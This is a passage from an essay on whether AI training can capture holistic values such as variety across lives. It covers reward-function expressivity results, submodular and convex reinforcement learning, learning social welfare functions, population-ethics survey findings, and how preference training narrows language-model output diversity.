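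The Cosmos Institute's objection that no planner could map and score experience therefore has more force here than against the Saturation View as a theory of value. We can believe that variety matters without knowing how much of it human-like lives provide, but we would need to know this to calculate the share of possible value that a future achieves.

The choice between futures is even harder when we are unsure which theory is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a riskier one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three utilitarian views that set different limits on value. To combine the views, they have to decide how much is at stake on each. The safe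 option comes out much better under one method of deciding this, slightly better under another, and much worse under a third.

One commenter on a summary of the essay, who works on AI alignment, doubts that the answers would change what anyone should do now. MacAskill partly agrees. He considers the difficulty of improving the long-run future the strongest argument against making it a priority, and worries that such abstract reasoning could lead people astray. He thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He therefore favors working towards what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself to a near-best future, rather than towards any particular future. Such a society would probably keep many options open and let many moral views flourish. Even a total utilitarian then has a reason to protect variety for now, because filling galaxies with copies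 would be hard to undo.

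## Can a reward function express a holistic aim?

Even if we agreed on how much variety is worth, a developer who wanted an AI system to promote it would need to turn that value into a training signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. In the standard version, each reward depends only on the latest state and action, and later rewards may count for less. The objective is therefore additive over time, much as total utilitarianism adds up welfare across people.

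### What an ordinary reward function can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals fit this description. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A goal fits if it satisfies five axioms:

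- Completeness: we can compare any two gambles, even if we are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when we mix each of them with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
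- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed discount, which can depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They let us give every history a score and rank gambles by their expected score. A holist can accept all four, because the score can depend on the whole pattern of a history. We can turn the score into rewards by making the reward at each step equal to the change in score. But to calculate the next reward, we may have to remember everything that has happened so far.

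The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, the score u then has the form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1.

Anyone who values variety within a history has to reject this axiom. Suppose a history is worth the number of different kinds of thing in it. A history containing only a and one containing only b are each worth 1, so the difference between them is 0. If we put an a in front of each, they are worth 1 and 2, so the difference is now 1, and no discount can turn 0 into 1. The axiom resembles separability, with earlier steps in place of the background population.

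Some views about variety conflict with continuity instead. On one of Baum and Owe's views, diversity would only break ties in welfare, so no gain in diversity could justify even a tiny risk of losing welfare. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify when preferences like this need a reward made of two numbers, where the second matters only when options tie on the first.

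A single reward function is also limited in how it can combine several values. Suppose one reward measures happiness and another measures freedom. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can reproduce our ranking of policies only if we rank them by a weighted sum of the two expected totals. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out multiplying the totals, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest for such factors, or judging a policy by whichever total is lower. Unless the discounting is very steep, no reward function can have a total that is a curved version of another reward's total, levelling off as value does on the Saturation View. With such a curve, the value of another unit depends on how many the agent already has.

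These results use a strict standard, under which the reward function must rank every policy correctly. A weaker standard requires only that one particular policy come out best, and some reward function can meet it if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. The weaker standard is also of little use to a developer who doesn't yet know which policy is best.

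*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward function can fail to express even a very simple goal. In one example, an agent has two actions, red and blue, and must choose each one in exactly one of two states. Red-blue and blue-red are both correct. Together they contain the same choices in each state as red-red and blue-blue, so the two pairs of policies earn the same total reward. If both correct policies earn the maximum, both incorrect ones must earn it too. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, it succeeded less often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

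Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat such results as limits of one language for stating goals, which other languages may not share. What a developer needs to add depends on whether value lies in the history of a single run, its final outcome, or the mix across many runs.

### When value depends on the history of one run

Suppose an agent chooses a or b three times, and the value of the sequence is the number of different options it contains. The sequence aab is better than aaa, so b must earn more than a on the third choice. But bba is better than bbb, so a must earn more than b on the third choice. No fixed rewards can satisfy both conditions, even if we set them separately for each of the three choices.

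Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state records which kinds the agent has already chosen, we can give a reward of 1 for the first of each kind and 0 for repeats. The sequence aab then earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while aaa earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The reward again depends only on the current state and action, because the state now contains the relevant part of the history.

With two kinds, there are four possible records: neither, only a, only b, or both. With k kinds there are 2ᵏ, which is about a million for 20 kinds. If value also depends on how many of each kind there are, up to nine, 20 kinds give 10²⁰ records. Storing one record is easy, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough for 20 kinds, but learning what to do in so many states is hard.

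Some goals need much less memory. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) studies rewards that depend on the history only through a small number of stages, such as the three needed for fetching a key and then opening a door. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which history-dependent preferences can still be evaluated one step at a time. This provides a basis for reducing what the agent has to remember. But counting kinds doesn't allow a shorter record, because for any two different sets of past choices, there is some future choice that would be rewarded differently.

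In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) look for good policies without solving the whole problem exactly. A value function is submodular if an item never adds more value to a collection than it would add to part of that collection. The number of kinds of item in a collection is submodular, since a painting adds 1 if the collection has no paintings and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm rewards the agent for the value each step adds to what it has already done.

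In one simulation, a drone had to survey gorilla nests in a wildlife sanctuary. With ordinary rewards, which stay the same however often the drone visits a place, it got stuck over an area with many nests. When the reward counted only the value of newly covered ground, the drone did about as well as one whose policy could use its complete history. Memory mattered more in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, where an agent without memory explored mainly one room and an agent with memory learned to explore both.

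Prajapat and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value for every submodular goal, unless every problem in the class NP has a randomised algorithm that runs in only slightly more than polynomial time. If the agent can move almost at will from any state to any other, their method guarantees about 63% of the best possible value. In general, it guarantees at least 1 − c of that value, where the curvature c is the largest fraction of an item's value that other items can take away.

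The guarantee is strongest when the goal is nearly additive. If a repeat is always worth at least 80% as much as the first of its kind, c is at most 0.2 and the guarantee is at least 80%. For someone who thinks exact copies add no value, c is 1 and the guarantee is zero. The Saturation View would give a stronger guarantee as long as most of the map was far from saturated.

De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to synergy, where items are worth more together than apart, as in many organic unities. One of their examples is designing a molecule, in which certain combinations of atoms work especially well. Their algorithm replaces the value of the whole with an additive approximation that is exact for the agent's current path. It then solves the resulting ordinary problem, makes a new approximation around the solution, and repeats. For synergy,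 curvature is the largest fraction of an item's contribution that depends on the other items. Their formulas guarantee the following shares of the best possible value after one round:

| Curvature | Goals that reward diversity | Goals that reward synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 60% | None |

Moral examples can easily fall outside this range. In Fletcher's case of the admired man, pleasure is worth 5 by itself but adds 15 if the admiration is real, so the synergy curvature is at least 2/3. The algorithm may still work well, and in experiments by De Santi and colleagues it did much better than ordinary rewards even when the formulas gave no guarantee. But De Santi and colleagues also prove that, for some goals combining diversity and synergy, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the best possible value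 greater than 1 minus the synergy curvature, unless P = NP.

Later research has tried to make these methods faster and extend them to teams. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) aims to handle larger problems, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) presents a method for several agents that is guaranteed to achieve at least half the best possible value. Teams are difficult because ten agents that can each be in 100 states have 10²⁰ joint states.

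*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids this by choosing the agents' policies one after another and letting each agent remember only its last few steps. This guarantees at least (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the best possible value, where c now measures how much older events can reduce the value of current ones. In the paper's example, drones monitor traffic, and a road they have already checked gradually becomes worth checking again. If older visits can reduce the value of a new one by at most 13.5%, the drones achieve at least 46% of the best possible value.

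The guarantee would be zero if the roads never became worth checking again. This makes the method hard to apply to the Saturation View, because on that view a life lived long ago uses up as much of the map as a similar life today. An agent that forgot the ancient Egyptians would escape the Egyptology objection, but it would be pursuing a different goal from the one the Saturation View describes.

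### When value depends on the finished outcome

A developer might care only about the result of a run, such as a completed painting or a planned city. An ordinary reward function can express this if the final state shows everything that matters. The agent receives a single reward at the end, equal to the value of the result. That value can be as holistic as we like, because there are no other rewards to add to it.

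A single score for a whole run gives little information about which choices were good. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) demonstrates this with an example in which one of two actions is slightly better at each step, but the learner receives only a high or low label for the whole run. Suppose there are 20 steps, and the better action is worth 0.55 instead of 0.45. Choosing correctly at one step then raises the chance of a high label by only half a percentage point, and it would take more than 100,000 runs to distinguish this reliably from luck. If the learner received the reward for each step, it could find the better action by trying each one once.

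End-of-run rewards aren't always this uninformative. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that under some conditions they are statistically as good as rewards at every step, but for some problems they are fundamentally worse.

If we can value unfinished outcomes, we can spread the final reward over the run by rewarding each improvement as it happens. These smaller rewards add up to the same total, and Prajapat and colleagues found that using them made learning less noisy. An unfinished collection is easy to value by the number of kinds it contains, but an unfinished painting is harder to value, since it may be worth almost nothing even when the painter is close to a masterpiece.

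Learning from final outcomes is harder still when the outcome is the whole future, because the agent needs many runs and humanity has only one future. The agent would have to learn from simulations or from people's judgements about much smaller outcomes, and then apply what it learned to a choice nobody had made before.

### When value depends on the mix across runs

Now suppose that a thousand copies of an agent each produce either a or b, and we want an equal mix. If each copy produces a with probability p, its expected reward is

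p × r(a) + (1 − p) × r(b).

If either a or b earns more than the other, the copies' combined reward is highest when every copy produces the one that earns more. If both earn the same, every mix earns the same, including all a or all b. So no fixed reward for each run can make the equal mix strictly best. Giving each copy a memory of its own run doesn't help, because the relevant information is in the other runs.

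This preference conflicts with the Independence axiom only if we treat each run as a separate outcome. The axiom implies that if a and b are equally good, any gamble between them is just as good. If we instead treat all thousand runs as one outcome, we can score the whole collection and rank gambles over collections by their expected scores. The developer then needs a set-level objective, which scores the collection as a whole. A developer who wants a language model to give varied answers would need the same kind of objective.

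Convex reinforcement learning handles some objectives of this kind. It evaluates a policy by the proportion of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. In this example, we could score the mix as 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a monoculture and 1 for an equal mix. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed reward function can pick out the best policies for some goals like this, because every reward function has an optimal policy that never randomises.

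They solve this by repeatedly changing the rewards. After a round in which every copy produces a, the algorithm raises the reward for b, so the next policy produces only b. The average of the two policies is the equal mix. With suitable learning methods, the average approaches the best possible mix, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. But each policy by itself may still produce a monoculture, so instead of deploying only the latest one, the developer has to combine them, for example by choosing a policy at random for each copy.

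The guarantee requires that a mix of two patterns of behaviour is never worth less than the average of their separate values. Goals on which variety has diminishing returns meet this condition, but some goals that involve synergy do not. For goals that do, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the guarantees to environments with too many states to list in a table. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version that guards against worst cases. It proves convergence to the best overall solution when the environment is small enough to list in a table and the agent has a model of it.

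An agent can get the proportions right on average and still get a poor result in a single attempt. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a significant mismatch between the usual objective, which assumes infinitely many runs, and what an agent achieves in a limited number. Suppose there are 20 equally good kinds of life, and 20 copies of an agent each choose one to produce at random. The expected proportions are perfect, but on average the copies produce only about 13 of the 20 kinds. If they coordinated, they could produce all 20.

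A larger population helps only if it grows faster than the number of kinds. A million copies choosing at random among 20 kinds would almost certainly produce every kind, but a trillion copies choosing among a trillion kinds would miss about 37% of them. If a near-best future needs trillions of trillions of kinds, as Forethought suggests, even an enormous civilisation could miss many of them unless its members took account of what the others were doing.

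## Can holistic preferences be learned from human judgements?

A developer who can't write down how much variety is worth might try to learn it from people. Companies that build language models already learn objectives this way. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a separate reward model to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For this to work with a holistic aim, people's choices have to reveal the aim and the reward model has to be able to represent it.

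### From choices to scores

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, start from a standard account of such choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Each item has a score r, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the fitted score for A is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. The model then predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

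This assumes that preferences don't run in a circle. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences. Zhong and colleagues handle such cases by looking for a lottery over the options, with probabilities set so that no option beats it more than half the time.

For a holist, it also matters which items people are asked to compare. Suppose people compare a painter's life with a mathematician's. Half picture a world full of painters and choose the mathematician, and the other half picture a world full of mathematicians and choose the painter. If the model scores each life alone, the two lives get equal scores. Adding up those scores then makes a world of only painters as good as a world with both, although everyone wanted variety.

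The developer could instead ask people to compare whole populations and give each population its own score. That score can depend on how the lives fit together, but there are far more populations than lives.

### Too many combinations

If each of 20 possible lives counts independently, there are 20 values to learn. But those lives form 190 pairs that might interact, and 1,048,575 non-empty sets. With 40 lives, there are 780 pairs and about 1.1 trillion sets. If we could infer nothing about one set's value from the values of the others, we would have to ask about every set.

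We can reduce the number by assuming that only pairs interact. For 20 lives we then need 210 numbers, one for each life and one for each pair. But this assumption can go wrong in larger sets. Suppose a life is worth 1 by itself and we subtract 0.4 for each pair of copies. Two copies are worth 1.6 and three are worth 1.8, which looks like diminishing returns. Four copies contain six pairs, so adding the fourth lowers the total to 1.6. A model that fits judgements about two or three copies may therefore be badly wrong about a thousand.

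The problem is much easier if we know how to measure similarity. Suppose we score a population by its average welfare plus λ times a diversity score, which is 0 for copies and 1 for a fully varied population. Someone who prefers a million varied lives at welfare 99 to a million copies at 100 must have a λ above 1. If she prefers the copies when the varied lives are at 90, her λ is below 10. Ten more questions, each halving the range, would determine λ to within 0.01. However, λ only measures how much she values diversity as we have scored it. If our score gives hair colour as much weight as people's goals, her answers to questions about real populations won't fit any λ well.

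### How far do diminishing returns help?

Even if we don't know how similar lives are, we can still assume that value is submodular, with diminishing returns to adding lives. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, study how much this assumption helps. Their algorithm is given randomly chosen sets and the true value of each, and must estimate the values of most other sets drawn in the same way. An estimate is accurate to within a factor α if the true value lies between the estimate and α times the estimate.

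They give an algorithm that achieves an α of roughly √n for n items, provided that adding an item never lowers a set's value. They also prove that no algorithm using a feasible number of examples can guarantee an α much better than the cube root of n. If the number of items grows a thousandfold, the first bound grows by a factor of about 32 and the second by a factor of about 10, ignoring logarithmic factors.

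The proof constructs submodular functions in which an enormous number of sets can each have either a high or a low value, regardless of the others' values. Knowing the values of all but one of these sets wouldn't tell us whether the last one's was high or low, so the limit remains even if we can choose which sets to ask about.

The results are better if each item enters a set independently of the others and no item changes the set's value by more than 1. A simple algorithm then achieves an α that doesn't depend on the number of items, because such functions stay close to their average on almost all sets drawn this way.

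But monocultures are rare among possible sets. Suppose there are ten kinds of life with ten possible lives of each kind, and we toss a coin to decide whether to include each life. The chance of getting lives of only one kind is about one in 10²⁶. A model could be accurate on almost every set it might be trained on and still be wrong about all the monocultures. Balcan and Harvey's guarantee allows this because it covers only most sets.

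*Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) gives better learning bounds for functions that are close to additive. If every life always adds at least 80% of what it would be worth alone, adding up the separate values overestimates the value of the whole by at most 25%. The holistic values closest to additive are therefore the easiest to learn, as they are the easiest to optimise.

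### Learning a social welfare function

During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials made decisions about when to close schools and restaurants that helped some people and harmed others. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether we could infer from such decisions how the officials weighed people's interests.

They describe each option by a list of positive numbers, one for each person's welfare. The algorithm learns either from a score for each list or from comparisons between two lists. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the decision maker uses a weighted power mean:

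M = (a₁w₁ᵖ + a₂w₂ᵖ + … + a_d w_dᵖ)^(1/p),

where d is the number of people, the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1, and p sets the attitude to inequality. When p is 1, M is the weighted average. As p falls, M gives more priority to the worse off, and in the limit it depends only on the worst-off person. When p is 0, a weighted product replaces the formula.

A single comparison can rule out many values of p. Suppose one pair of people is at 9 and 1, another pair is at 4 each, and everyone has equal weight. If p is 1, the unequal pair is better, by 5 to 4. If p is 1/2, the pairs tie, and if p is 0, the equal pair is better, by 4 to 3. So anyone who prefers the equal pair must have a p below 1/2.

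If we know the weights, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, d, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. If we also have to learn the weights, the number grows with d log d, and the same increase in people multiplies it by about 2,000. Errors in the comparisons raise the bound further, by a factor of about 1.6 if each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong and 25 if the chance is 40%.

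Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from a nonprofit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each of 18 people involved, such as donors and volunteers, valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a p and a set of weights themselves, used them to generate noisy scores and comparisons, and checked whether their algorithm could recover the original values. With more data and less noise, the learned weights were closer to the true ones. The learned p was less reliable when the data were comparisons and the true p was negative. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when the decision maker uses a power mean, but the experiment did not test whether real decision makers use one.

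For a fixed population, every function in the class with a finite p is separable, even though the exponent 1/p applies to the whole sum. The exponent only changes the scale. If p is positive, M ranks options in the same order as a₁w₁ᵖ + a₂w₂ᵖ + …, which has one term for each person. If p is negative, M ranks them by the same sum with a minus sign, and if p is 0, by a weighted sum of logarithms. In the example with p = 1/2, a third person at 16 adds the same amount to both sides, so the pairs still tie.

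That excludes rank-weighted views, on which an unaffected person's welfare can reverse the ranking. These views needn't be hard to learn, because once we sort people by welfare, the value is an ordinary weighted sum, and Pardeshi and colleagues cite earlier work on learning such functions. Variety is a more serious omission. Lists of welfare numbers don't record it, so no algorithm could learn a preference for it from these data.

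### Choices that cannot tell two views apart

Even with the right data and a flexible enough model, ordinary choices may not show whether someone is a holist. This is an inference from Tarsney and Thomas's convergence results, not an experimental finding.

Suppose Ann is an average utilitarian in a world of 10 billion other people, whose average welfare is 50. We ask her thousands of questions about adding up to 1,000 people, each with a whole-number welfare between 0 and 100. Critical-level utilitarianism with a threshold of 50 predicts all her answers, except when it ranks the two options equally. A developer who preferred simple models might well choose this model.

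Suppose an AI system uses that model to choose an entire population, with no background population. It can create either 10 billion people at 100 or 100 billion people at 80. Ann prefers the first because its average is higher. The model scores the first at 500 billion and the second at 3 trillion, so the system creates the second, even though the model's training data contained no errors.

The Saturation View creates the same difficulty, because Forethought wants it to agree closely with total utilitarianism until there are astronomical numbers of similar lives. Suppose saturation lowers an option's score by 0.01 in a choice that would otherwise be a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, people would choose the other option 50.25% of the time. We would need about 160,000 answers to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence. If saturation lowered the score by only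 a billionth, we would need more than 10¹⁹ answers.

The problem is less severe for holists whose views affect how they judge small groups of things. Someone who wants variety among ten paintings or ten days will show this in everyday choices. But using a model to extend her preference to populations means assuming that she values variety between lives for the same reason, and she may not. The alternative is to ask people directly about extreme cases.

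### What people say about populations

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 5,776 people about such cases in nine experiments. In one, participants compared 1,000 people at welfare 100, the greatest happiness imaginable, with a larger but less happy population. The researchers told half the participants to answer quickly and half to reflect. The table gives the average answers, where 1 means the smaller population is definitely better, 4 that the two are equally good, and 7 that the larger one is definitely better.

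| Larger population | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants seem to care about both the total and the average, but their answers don't require holism. On critical-level utilitarianism with a threshold of about 70, the larger population is better in the first row, the two populations tie in the second, and the smaller one is better in the rest. That broadly matches the table, although such a high threshold is hard to believe, since it implies that adding a very happy life at level 60 makes the world worse.

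Another experiment is harder to explain without holism. Participants compared 1,000 people at a welfare level of 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at 10, and on average they preferred the smaller population. A different group compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, and on average they preferred the larger one. If value is additive, the first preference implies that adding a life at 10 makes the world worse, and the second implies that adding a life at −90 makes it better. These implications are inconsistent on any additive view where more welfare is better.

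It would be risky to train an AI system on these answers, though. When the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the existing average, participants tended to say it would be bad. In the group that considered unhappy populations, 35% answered the general question in line with total utilitarianism but the specific questions in line with average utilitarianism. Some participants may also have misunderstood the totals. In a separate experiment, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 at 40.

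Wording makes a large difference too. Caviola and colleagues asked what ratio of extremely happy to extremely unhappy people would make a world better than nothing, and the average answer was about 3 to 1. When they described mild happiness and suffering of equal intensity, it was about 1.5 to 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that the average was roughly 100 to 1 when people had to decide whether to push a button to create such a world. A reward model trained on one version of the question could give suffering dozens of times as much weight as one trained on another.

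People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, finds it very hard to get people to consider a new life's own value apart from its effects on parents and society. Caviola and colleagues told participants to assume that overpopulation was not a problem, but several still mentioned crowding. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the study, called it a strong start that needs further work.

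All these questions varied only the number of people and their happiness, so the answers don't show whether people value variety. A survey about copies would have a similar problem, since respondents might picture boredom or fake friendships even if the researchers ruled them out.

### When people disagree

Participants in the study also disagreed with one another. When the extra people were at 10 or −10, 40% gave the answer most favorable to average utilitarianism and 7% gave the answer most favorable to total utilitarianism. When they were at 90 or −90, the figures were 17% and 16%.

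An example from Zhong and colleagues shows what can go wrong if a developer pools such answers. Suppose half of the population scores a monoculture at 1, an even mixture of copies and varied lives at 1/2, and a fully varied future at 0. The other half reverses these scores. People then split evenly on every pair of options, so a single reward model gives all three the same score. It can't identify the mixture as a compromise, and a little noise in the data could make it give one of the extremes the highest score.

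Zhong and colleagues recommend recording which group each answer came from, learning a separate reward for each group, and then choosing a rule for combining them. If the rule maximises the lower of the two groups' scores, the mixture is best, because its lower score is 1/2 and each extreme's is 0. Adding the scores still leaves all three options tied. Choosing the rule is therefore a moral decision, and people who pool the data make it without noticing.

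Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, suggest that AI systems should follow only a partial ordering of society's preferences, which leaves some options unranked against each other. Nearly everyone might agree that a world of happy people is better than a world of miserable ones, without agreeing on whether adding copies of the same happy lives makes a world better. An ordinary reward model can't leave options unranked, because it gives every option a number.

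### Could language models answer for us?

A developer who needs millions of comparisons might ask a language model instead of people. No study seems to focus on how language models judge populations, but research on their other moral judgements gives reasons for caution. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on utilitarian dilemmas and found that their answers differed consistently from those of both ordinary people and moral theorists.

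Wording affects models too. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. He found that the model was often refusing to give advice. When he asked whether the action was morally permissible, instead of "Should I…?", 99% of its answers were utilitarian.

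Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about outcomes, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, making an outcome better should never make the model less likely to choose it. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test in 25% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 58% with it. For the full-size version, the figures were 41% and 59%.

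The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Holists can't easily excuse the failures, though. They think an outcome's value can depend on what surrounds it, but here the alternative stayed the same and only the outcome improved.

### Asking for reasons

Comparisons show what people choose but not why. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev all prefer a million varied lives at welfare 99 to a million copies of one life at welfare 100. Ben thinks the copies would be bored, Carla is unsure which lives are best and wants to hedge, and Dev thinks variety is good in itself. Their answers are identical as training data for a reward model. If we ask for their reasons, we can predict that Ben will change his mind once he accepts that the welfare scores already include boredom, and Carla once she is certain which lives are best.

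Asking about principles can also settle questions that comparisons leave open. Ann's ordinary choices might never distinguish her from a critical-level utilitarian, however many we observed, but we could ask her whether distant strangers should affect how we rank our options. If she accepted separability and the other axioms of Blackorby and colleagues' theorem, we would need to learn only her critical level and how much priority she gives to the worse off. If she rejected separability because she valued variety, we would know to ask her which differences between lives matter. Comparisons would still be useful for finding numbers such as λ.

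Holistic preferences are hard to learn from human judgements because people's principles can conflict with their choices, as they did for many of Caviola and colleagues' participants. A developer could point out the conflict and ask each person to revise one of the two, much as Chappell recommends adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. Someone who says that adding unhappy people is bad, but prefers the world with an extra thousand people at −90, would have to give up one of these answers. Her other answers may then support a holistic objective if she gives up the principle, or an additive one if she gives up the choice.

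## What happens when AI models are trained for variety?

Language models offer a small-scale test of a set-level objective. If five people ask a model for a joke about coffee, all five may get the same joke. The joke could be good, so the problem would show up only if the answers were scored as a set.

These experiments test whether developers can measure the variety of a set, train a model to increase it, and keep the individual answers good. They can't show whether variety in itself makes a future better, because jokes have no welfare and readers want new ones for ordinary reasons, such as boredom.

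### How preference training narrows the answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned to imitate the summaries that accompanied about 120,000 posts. The other started from that version and trained further against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each version then wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

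The RLHF version wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4, but its summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions showed none either, although Kirk and colleagues suspected their measures worked poorly on longer answers.

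Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain why RLHF can have this effect. If only reward mattered, a model could do no better than to give its highest-scoring answer every time, even if other answers tied with it. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

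π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its original probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.05, the better one becomes about seven times as likely as the other. A larger β should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased it, the summaries became both worse and less varied. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which a real model may not reach.

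According to the formula, equally good answers should keep their original proportions. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they don't, because the people who rate answers favor typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If each answer gets a typicality bonus of α × log π₀(y), the probabilities of equally good answers become proportional to π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 5, they end up at about 92%, 7% and 1%.

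To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a model that had not yet had preference training. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but the preference may not all be bias, because the more typical of two equally correct answers can be easier to follow.

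Either way, this makes it harder to learn a holistic aim from ordinary comparisons. Raters might all want a varied set of jokes and still train a model to repeat one, because each of them sees only two jokes at a time and slightly prefers the familiar one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as the data grow, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The same paper finds that training on examples doesn't inherently narrow a model's answers. They can be less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

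### Do different models give the same answers?

If each model repeated itself but different models gave different answers, people could still find variety by using several. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests, drawn from about 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. To compare two answers, they used another model to turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated a similarity score that is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

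The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a social media page about success. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

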